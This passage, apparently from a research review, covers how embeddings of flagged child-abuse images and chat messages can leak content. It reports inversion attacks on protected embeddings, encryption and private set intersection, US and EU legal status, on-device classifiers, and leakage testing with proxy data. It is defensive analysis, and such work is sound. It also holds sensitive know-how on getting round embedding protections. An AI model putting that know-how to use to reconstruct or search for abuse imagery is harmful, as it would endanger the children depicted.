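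- A general matrix takes up to 768 pairs. With fewer, the attacker recovers the part of a stolen embedding that is a combination of the embeddings they know. Real embeddings crowd into a limited set of directions, so a modest number of pairs can go a long way.

Chen and colleagues' attack, ALGEN, works by fitting such a map. One pair was enough for a ROUGE-L score of about 10 on ordinary web text, which is little better than the 7 that random vectors scored there. Thirty pairs took it above 20. They then attacked protected OpenAI embeddings, with these results:

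| Protection | Wording recovered (ROUGE-L) | Accuracy on the three-way task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| Secret matrix | 31.7 | 64.5% |
| Shuffled order | 33.9 | 72.0% |
| Random vectors in place of embeddings | 12.4 | 40.5% |

Measured from the random-vector floor, about three quarters of the recovery survived the secret matrix and more than four fifths survived the shuffling.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports a much better result for a related defence, which transforms an embedding before it goes to a search service. The ROUGE-L score of recovered text fell from 77 to between 18 and 22, and search recall fell by about 1%. But the test used Vec2Text, which does not begin by fitting a map from matched pairs. Until someone tests an attack that does, the figures show protection only against an attacker who does not know about the transformation.

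A rotation leaks information even without matched pairs. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) explains, for language models that run on someone else's server, that a rotation preserves the length of each embedding and the distance between any two, and that the lengths alone may reveal which words a user typed. In a store of flagged pictures, images of the same victim would stay clustered together. Jha and colleagues' translation without matched pairs relies on the shape of the whole collection, which a rotation also preserves. A secret matrix takes little computation and will stop a thief who has one stolen embedding and nothing to compare it with, but a platform that lets people upload items and see the stored result gives them the pairs.

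### Encryption and secure hardware

Ordinary encryption protects the embeddings on a stolen disk or backup. But the server has to decrypt them to compare them with a new item, and anyone who controls the server at that moment can copy them.

Homomorphic encryption removes that step. It lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Accuracy hardly changes. The key has to be stored off the server, because a thief who takes both the key and the encrypted data can decrypt it.

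Encryption slows the comparisons. In Rahimi and colleagues' tests on a desktop processor, 512 comparisons with an older open-source system took 465 seconds, or about 0.9 seconds each. At that speed, checking one chat message against an index of 13,000 entries, one at a time, would take more than three hours. A newer encryption scheme took about 0.025 seconds per comparison, which would cut the check to five and a half minutes. Packing many comparisons into one operation would be faster still, but a busy chat service has to answer immediately.

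With secure hardware, the processor sets aside a region of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read, and the classifier runs inside it at close to normal speed. The platform has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to extract data from several such designs.

Encryption and secure hardware protect the stored embeddings but not the answers to queries. The 50-score attack works however the embeddings are protected, so an encrypted store also needs a limit on queries.

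### Comparing two lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Hawkes and colleagues propose it for services such as Take It Down, where victims currently hand over the perceptual hashes of their pictures. A victim would hold a short list of hashes, and a platform would hold a very long one covering every picture it stores. The platform would learn which of its own pictures a victim had reported, and nothing about the victim's other pictures.

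One way to do this is to raise numbers to secret powers. Suppose the victim's codes are 4 and 9 and the platform's are 6, 9 and 13. Both sides agree to keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The victim picks 3 as a secret power, and the platform picks 5.

1. The victim's device raises its codes to the power 3 and sends the remainders, 18 and 16.
2. The platform raises those to the power 5 and gets 3 and 6, which it keeps.
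3. The platform raises its own codes to the power 5 and sends the remainders, 2, 8 and 4.
4. The victim's device raises those to the power 3 and returns 8, 6 and 18, in the same order.
5. The platform compares its two lists. The number 6 is in both, and it is second in the list that came back, so the platform's second code, 9, is a match.

The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference, so (9³)⁵ and (9⁵)³ are the same number. The platform learns that the victim has one other code but not that it is 4. With a divisor as small as 23, anybody could try every possible power, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impossible in practice.

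The matching is exact, so if recompressing a picture flips a single bit of its perceptual hash, the scrambled numbers no longer agree. The problem is worse for embeddings, because those of two copies almost never agree in every digit. A platform would have to reduce them to short codes first. Apple's abandoned plan for scanning iCloud photographs did this, using NeuralHash to make the codes and private set intersection to compare them. Scale is another obstacle, as Hawkes and colleagues note that large platforms store billions of pictures. In 2024 they knew of no protocol that both handled lists of such unequal size and let a third party, such as the charity that runs Take It Down, do the work for victims.

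Private set intersection does not protect a list from its own holder. The platform still has the plain codes for every picture it stores, and an attacker who breaks in can try to invert them. If the charity collected victims' codes in plain form to run the matching, it would hold the same kind of codes that Hawkes and colleagues partly reversed. Running the victim's half of the protocol on their own device avoids that, but the device then has to take part whenever a platform checks new uploads.

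A dishonest platform could also add to its list the hash of a picture it does not store, to find out whether anyone has reported that picture. This is a dictionary attack carried out through the protocol. In scanning systems, the risk is that whoever supplies the list could misuse it. Critics of Apple's plan objected that Apple or NCMEC, under government pressure, could add hashes of pictures that had nothing to do with abuse.

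## When can such embeddings be released or shared?

No protection prevents all leakage from an embedding while keeping it fully useful, so an organisation that holds embeddings of flagged material has to decide who else may have them. The decision depends on what the recipient could do with them, what the law allows, and how much good sharing them would do.

### What sharing would achieve

Detectors of new abuse images learn best from abuse images, which very few organisations are allowed to hold. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), a study based on material from the Polish public agency NASK-Dyżurnet, names limited access to data as the biggest obstacle. Its researchers think that models trained on adult pornography cover only part of the problem. Police forces hold a lot of abuse material but, as Kale and colleagues point out, may lack the money or technical staff to build detectors.

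Embeddings seem to offer a way around this, because the police could keep the pictures and share only numbers. Hash sharing is an encouraging precedent. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, credits hash matching with the vast majority of the abuse imagery that platforms identify and report. Shared embeddings might similarly help platforms identify new images.

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful a small set of embeddings can be. The study used 2,138 pictures held by Brazil's Federal Police, 836 of which show abuse. Only the researchers who work in law enforcement had access to the pictures. Seven models built for related tasks, such as detecting nudity, poses or types of room, produced features for each picture, and a small classifier was trained on these features to identify the abuse images. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight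 to abuse images and other pictures, was 90.0%. An older system trained only on public data reached a plain accuracy of 79.8% on the same collection. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that embeddings of a few hundred abuse images are valuable.

The experiment also gives some direct evidence of what embeddings of real abuse images reveal. The officer responsible for the collection looked at maps that place similar embeddings close together, with the pictures attached. The nudity model's embeddings formed groups by gender, degree of nudity and type of abuse. The scene models' embeddings formed groups for bedrooms, bathtubs and beaches. On the map from a model that estimates age and gender from faces, pictures of the same person often appeared together. These are one officer's impressions, without error rates, and nobody tried to reconstruct a picture from its embedding.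 But they agree with what Thiel found in LAION's embeddings, and they suggest that someone who stole the embeddings could sort them by victim and by place.

Ernesto and colleagues published their code and built on models that are already public. They did not release the small classifier because it was trained on embeddings of abuse images, and they call it the only part of the system that cannot be distributed.

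### Who may hold abuse images, hashes and embeddings

Kale and colleagues summarise the position from a mainly American perspective:

| | Access abuse images | Access hashes | Train on abuse images | Generate abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and platforms | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
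| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other countries have different rules. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* that the British government forbids anyone, including the police, from training models on its national database of abuse images.

The table has no column for embeddings. A US platform that learns of abuse imagery must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible (Justia, *Reporting requirements of providers*), and Kale and colleagues note that it must also retain material. The platform could therefore compute embeddings from some abuse images while it holds them, but Kale and colleagues say only that this may be allowed in certain cases.

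The statute on sharing is no clearer. The text in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258C* lets NCMEC give platforms "hash values or other unique identifiers" for particular images, but not the images themselves. The 2021 version in Justia's *18 U.S.C. § 2258C* (2021) allows this only so that the platform can stop online exploitation of children. An embedding arguably fits "other unique identifiers", since two different images hardly ever share one. But if software can turn the embedding back into the image, a court might treat it as the image, which the section excludes. The permission also covers only sharing by NCMEC, so a platform that wants to send embeddings to another platform would need a different legal basis.

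### Could an embedding count as an image?

US law defines a "visual depiction" broadly. The definition in 18 U.S.C. 2256(5), as published on govinfo, includes undeveloped film and electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress added the words about data in 1996, according to the amendment notes in CustomsMobile's reprint of the US Code. In 2008 it extended them to transmitted data that is not permanently stored, according to govinfo's notes. A related definition elsewhere in the criminal code uses nearly the same wording, as does Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978.

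The clause clearly covers an ordinary JPEG file, which, like an embedding, is a string of numbers that shows nothing until software decodes it. No US court appears to have decided whether the clause covers embeddings.

The argument that the clause covers embeddings starts from its wording. The clause applies to data that can be converted into an image, and it sets no minimum for how much detail must survive or how easy the conversion must be. Congress also included undeveloped film, which needs chemicals and a darkroom to become an image.

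The main argument against this is that an image generator can turn any 768 numbers into some picture, including numbers from a photo of a dog or a random number generator. If producing a picture were enough, the clause would cover almost all data. A court would probably have to ask whether the picture's content comes from the embedding or the generator, which researchers test with baselines.

On that reading, the patch grid of a general encoder carries the most legal risk, because decoders rebuild close copies of pictures from it. A single summary vector from a frozen encoder carries less, since reconstructions from it have been poor. A court would also have reason to be cautious about ruling that a blurred reconstruction is enough. PhotoDNA hashes yield blurred thumbnails, so such a ruling would turn hash lists into collections of illegal images, even though Congress has expressly allowed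 NCMEC to share hashes.

Embeddings of chat messages fall outside this definition, which covers only images, although they can give away a child's name.

The legal status of a stored embedding could also change over time. If "capable of conversion" depends on existing software, an embedding that nobody can convert this year could fall under the clause next year, after someone publishes a better attack. Platforms that keep embeddings for a long time face this risk.

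The definition of child pornography in section 2256(8), as CustomsMobile prints it, includes computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" those of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. A sharp reconstruction from an embedding could therefore be illegal even if the generator invented the child's face. This constrains defenders too. According to Kale and colleagues' table, a hotline may hold abuse images but may not generate them, so in the United States perhaps only law enforcement could lawfully run a full reconstruction attack on real abuse embeddings.

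### When is an embedding personal data in Europe?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking account of cost, time and available technology. Published inversion attacks are therefore relevant to this test, and an embedding can become personal data as attacks get cheaper.

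The embedding of a flagged picture may identify both the child in it and the user who uploaded it. If a platform stores the embedding next to an account number, the record is personal data about the uploader, even if nobody can invert the embedding. If the platform removes the account number, the child may still be identifiable.

Whether an embedding is personal data may depend on who holds it. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an IP address can be personal data for a website that has legal means of identifying its user. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that data stripped of names may be personal for the organisation that can restore the names but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to do so. By that logic, a platform that still has the original picture holds personal data, while a partner who receives only a protected embedding may not. The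 embedding is more likely to be personal data for the partner if the encoder is public or the partner has other pictures to compare. The Court does not appear to have ruled on embeddings.

An embedding that is personal data may also be subject to stricter rules. The GDPR restricts the processing of biometric data to identify people, which covers a face-recognition embedding in a matching system but probably not a CLIP embedding that a platform uses only to score a picture for nudity. Information about a person's sex life has similar protection, and information about criminal offences has its own restrictions. An embedding labelled "child sexual abuse" could count as both kinds of information.

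Weights can raise the same issue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its maker has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

### Five situations

| Situation | What an attacker has | Likely leak | Benefit | Condition that would justify it |
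|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see only a score | Their own uploads and the scores | Very little about other people's items, but many precise scores can give away the classification head | Small platforms can use a detector they could not build | Rounded scores, known customers, a limit on queries |
| One organisation keeps the embeddings | After a break-in, the whole store and often the encoder | Short messages almost word for word, the subjects of pictures, links between pictures | Better detectors later, and a search for variants | The organisation guards and deletes them as strictly as the originals |
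| A vetted partner receives them | The same, from either organisation | The same | Pooled examples of rare kinds of abuse | The partner could lawfully hold the originals, and a trained detector would not do instead |
| Users' devices hold the classifier | The weights and unlimited attempts | Traces of training items, and everything in any reference list on the device | Detection inside encrypted apps | No embeddings of flagged items on the device, and weights that pass a leakage test |
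| Anyone can download the embeddings | Everything, indefinitely | Whatever any future attack can recover | Independent checks and open research | Publishing the originals would be acceptable |

Exposing only a score is the easiest option to justify. The main remaining risk is that offenders could use the service to find out which pictures pass, so the operator needs to know who its customers are.

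Keeping embeddings inside one organisation can be hard to justify, because permission to hold the originals usually expires. If a company deletes an abuse image at the end of its retention period but keeps the embedding, it may no longer have a legal basis for holding that record. It should either delete both together or have evidence from a leakage test that the embedding reveals much less than the image.

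Partners often need less access than they request. In the Brazilian experiment, the police ran the researchers' code on police machines, so the researchers got their results without receiving the embeddings. Kale and colleagues say hotlines can also give institutions that build detectors limited, secure access to material, but warn that such access needs careful rules to prevent misuse and leaks. Sending embeddings makes most sense when several organisations each hold a few examples of a rare kind of abuse and none has enough to train a detector alone. Even then, one of them could train on the pooled embeddings and return only a detector, leaving one copy of the pooled embeddings to protect.

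Publication is different because nobody can undo it. People who downloaded LAION's embeddings before it withdrew them still have their copies. A publisher also has to consider future attacks. Someone who published embeddings of private messages in 2020, after testing them against the attacks known then, would have exposed the wording of many of them three years later, when Vec2Text appeared.

### Classifiers on users' devices

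End-to-end encryption hides messages from the company that carries them, so its servers can't check them for abuse images. One proposed answer is client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's phone before the phone encrypts them. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) defends the idea. At the time, Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They wrote that the paper was not government policy.

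Levy and Robinson also warn, as critics do, that it may be possible to recover meaningful information about the original images from a set of perceptual hashes or from a model trained on abuse images. They single out model inversion and membership inference as attacks that designers must consider. Both are much easier on a phone than on a server, because the phone's owner can take the app apart and run the model as often as they like. An offender could also use the classifier to search the web for abuse images, or to test whether it recognises a particular picture. Levy and Robinson respond to the concern about searching by saying that charities and police could use larger server models to find the same pictures and have them removed.

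For hash lists, they suggest sending each phone only a random portion, mainly to save storage. This would do little to protect the list from a determined group. If each phone received a random 1% of the entries, anyone who collected the portions from 300 phones would have about 95% of the list, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Matching on a server, or splitting the computation between the phone and a server, keeps the list off the phone altogether. They say the equivalent for classifiers is too slow for immediate use.

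Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They argue, in part, that tampering matters less than critics suppose. An offender who sends pictures to other offenders may disable the scanner, but a child being groomed by an adult has no reason to disable one that offers a warning. This is a good argument about evasion, but it does not address leaks, because the offender can install the child's app on a spare phone and extract the model from it. The safeguards they discuss at length, which are checks by human moderators, audits of the image list and protection against modified apps, do not stop someone from studying a model they already have.

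A classifier that runs on users' devices therefore needs a stricter standard than the same classifier on a server. It should contain no reference list of embeddings of flagged items. A phone app built like Roblox's Sentinel would give every user thousands of embeddings of removed chat messages, in the form that is easiest to invert. A head trained on a few hundred abuse images poses a similar but smaller risk, because reconstruction attacks have worked at that scale.

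### Detectors that never train on abuse images

A safer detector would contain nothing from abuse images in the first place. The protocol that Coelho and colleagues propose aims at this. It uses a proxy task, a related problem for which public data exist, such as estimating age, detecting nudity or recognising types of room. The protocol has five steps:

1. Researchers work with the police to learn which features of the material matter.
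2. They define a proxy task, with public data and a way to score results.
3. They measure how well existing methods do on it.
4. They design a better method, still on public data.
5. The police test the finished model on real material, and the results inform the next choice of task.

The researchers tried this with indoor scenes, because officers had told them that abuse images rarely show public places. They trained an encoder on public photographs, then classified each new picture by comparing its embedding with those of five labelled examples of each type. The police ran the final model on real material only once. On the Brazilian collection that Ernesto and colleagues later used, it separated abuse images from others with 65.4% accuracy.

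That is far below the 90.0% that Ernesto and colleagues reached by training a small classifier on embeddings of abuse images. The comparison is loose, because their system combined seven models, while this one used only an encoder trained on scenes. Keeping abuse material out of the encoder's training probably explains some of the gap.

Coelho and colleagues rightly conclude that police forces can share such a model without sensitive data leaking through its weights. But to recognise abuse, the model also needs the embeddings of its five labelled abuse images, which leak information like any other embeddings. A police force that shares the model should leave these embeddings out and let the recipient compute new ones from its own material.

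Clean weights can still be misused. Coelho and colleagues warn that an offender could use the public models to search large datasets for abuse images. Ernesto and colleagues raise the same concern about publishing instructions for building a detector.

### Testing for leaks with lawful pictures

Before sharing embeddings, an organisation can measure what they reveal by running tests on proxy data, which are lawful pictures or messages that stand in for the sensitive ones. A good set of pictures would show consenting adults, each photographed several times in their own home, so that the testers know which pictures share a person or a room. None of the pictures should have been used to train the encoder or the attacker's models.

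The testers first need a baseline, which they get by running the attack with the embedding of a different but similar picture or, for text, with no embedding.

They then retrain the strongest available attacks to account for any noise or rounding, and run them on the embeddings exactly as the organisation would release them.

Identification gives the clearest score. Suppose the testers give the attacker 1,000 protected embeddings, one at a time, and a list of 10,000 candidate photographs that includes the right one. A blind guess is right once in 10,000 times, or 0.01%. Say the attack found the right photograph 80% of the time before protection and 4% afterwards. The organisation could truthfully announce that it had cut successful matches by 95%. But

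4% / 0.01% = 400

so the attacker still does 400 times better than chance, and identifies about 40 of the 1,000 pictures where a guesser would expect to identify none. The multiple depends on the length of the list, since with 100 candidates it could never exceed 100, so a report should always state both numbers.

A low rate per picture can also hide a high rate per person. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, use a simple formula for the chance that an adversary with n independent tries succeeds at least once, when each try succeeds with probability r:

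1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 4% and 50 pictures of the same child, this comes to about 87%. The true figure would be lower because pictures from one room on one day are not independent, but it could still be far above 4%.

Even if the attack fails on all 1,000 pictures, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 times chance. A rate of 0.3% would produce no successes in 1,000 attempts about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above chance (0.01%) with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

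Attributes need a different score, because plain accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pictures show a school uniform. Someone who always answers "no uniform" is right 95% of the time without looking at any embedding. An attack that finds 300 of the uniforms and raises 95 false alarms is right about 97% of the time, only two points better. Yet about three quarters of the 395 pictures it flags show a uniform. The testers should therefore report how many of the sensitive cases an attack finds, and at what rate of false alarms.

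### How far do the results carry over to abuse material?

A leak on proxy data is good evidence of a leak on abuse images from the same encoder. Finding no leak on proxy data is much weaker evidence that there is none on abuse images, partly because abuse images differ from public photographs. Coelho and colleagues' room classifier had an accuracy of 69.3% on public photographs, but a balanced accuracy of 43.4% on 374 pictures from a police collection, with public photographs as the labelled examples. Officers had told them that public photographs of bedrooms look like pictures from a magazine, and real abuse often takes place in darker, poorer rooms.

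When the researchers replaced the public examples with five police pictures of each type of room, accuracy on the police collection rose to 63.4%. The scores are averaged slightly differently, but they suggest that a few examples of the right kind help a great deal. An offender with a collection of abuse images has such examples, while the people who test the defence usually do not, so an attack trained on holiday snapshots may understate what an offender could recover.

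Choosing the proxy is also hard. Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing children from an image generator's training data stops it from producing abuse images. They could not lawfully generate such images, so they tested whether the generator could draw a child wearing glasses. They acknowledge that abuse images are more complex. Their test covered only pictures with faces, but offenders may keep faces out of the frame so that nobody can identify the child. Ernesto and colleagues report that about one in ten pictures in the Brazilian collection has no visible face. A leakage test that scores only face matches would miss a child whom a neighbour could recognise from a bedspread in the picture.

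They also report that most people in that collection have lighter skin, which does not match the pattern of abuse in Brazil. If a test set has the same skew, its average leak rate could hide a higher rate for children with darker skin, so testers should report results for each group.

Tests on proxy pictures cannot fully show how much information leaks from an encoder retrained on abuse images, because that encoder may have learned to tell particular victims apart. The closest lawful substitute is to retrain a copy on many pictures of a few consenting adults, then test whether its embeddings identify them better than the original's do. The copy could still differ from the encoder retrained on abuse images in ways this test would miss.

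Creţu and colleagues add that a test gives assurance only against the attacks it includes, and that offenders are patient, highly motivated and likely to pool their resources. A test that limits the attacker to one day on one graphics card therefore represents them poorly.

Some of the uncertainty could be removed without giving outsiders any abuse images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) argue that such data should stay forever in the sole possession of law enforcement, and they built software that lets researchers learn about a collection without seeing it. Researchers could likewise develop a leakage test on proxy data and send the code to the police, who would run it on embeddings of real material and return only the scores. Identification and attribute tests compare embeddings and produce no pictures, so they avoid the legal problem of generating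 abuse images, and a hotline could run them too.
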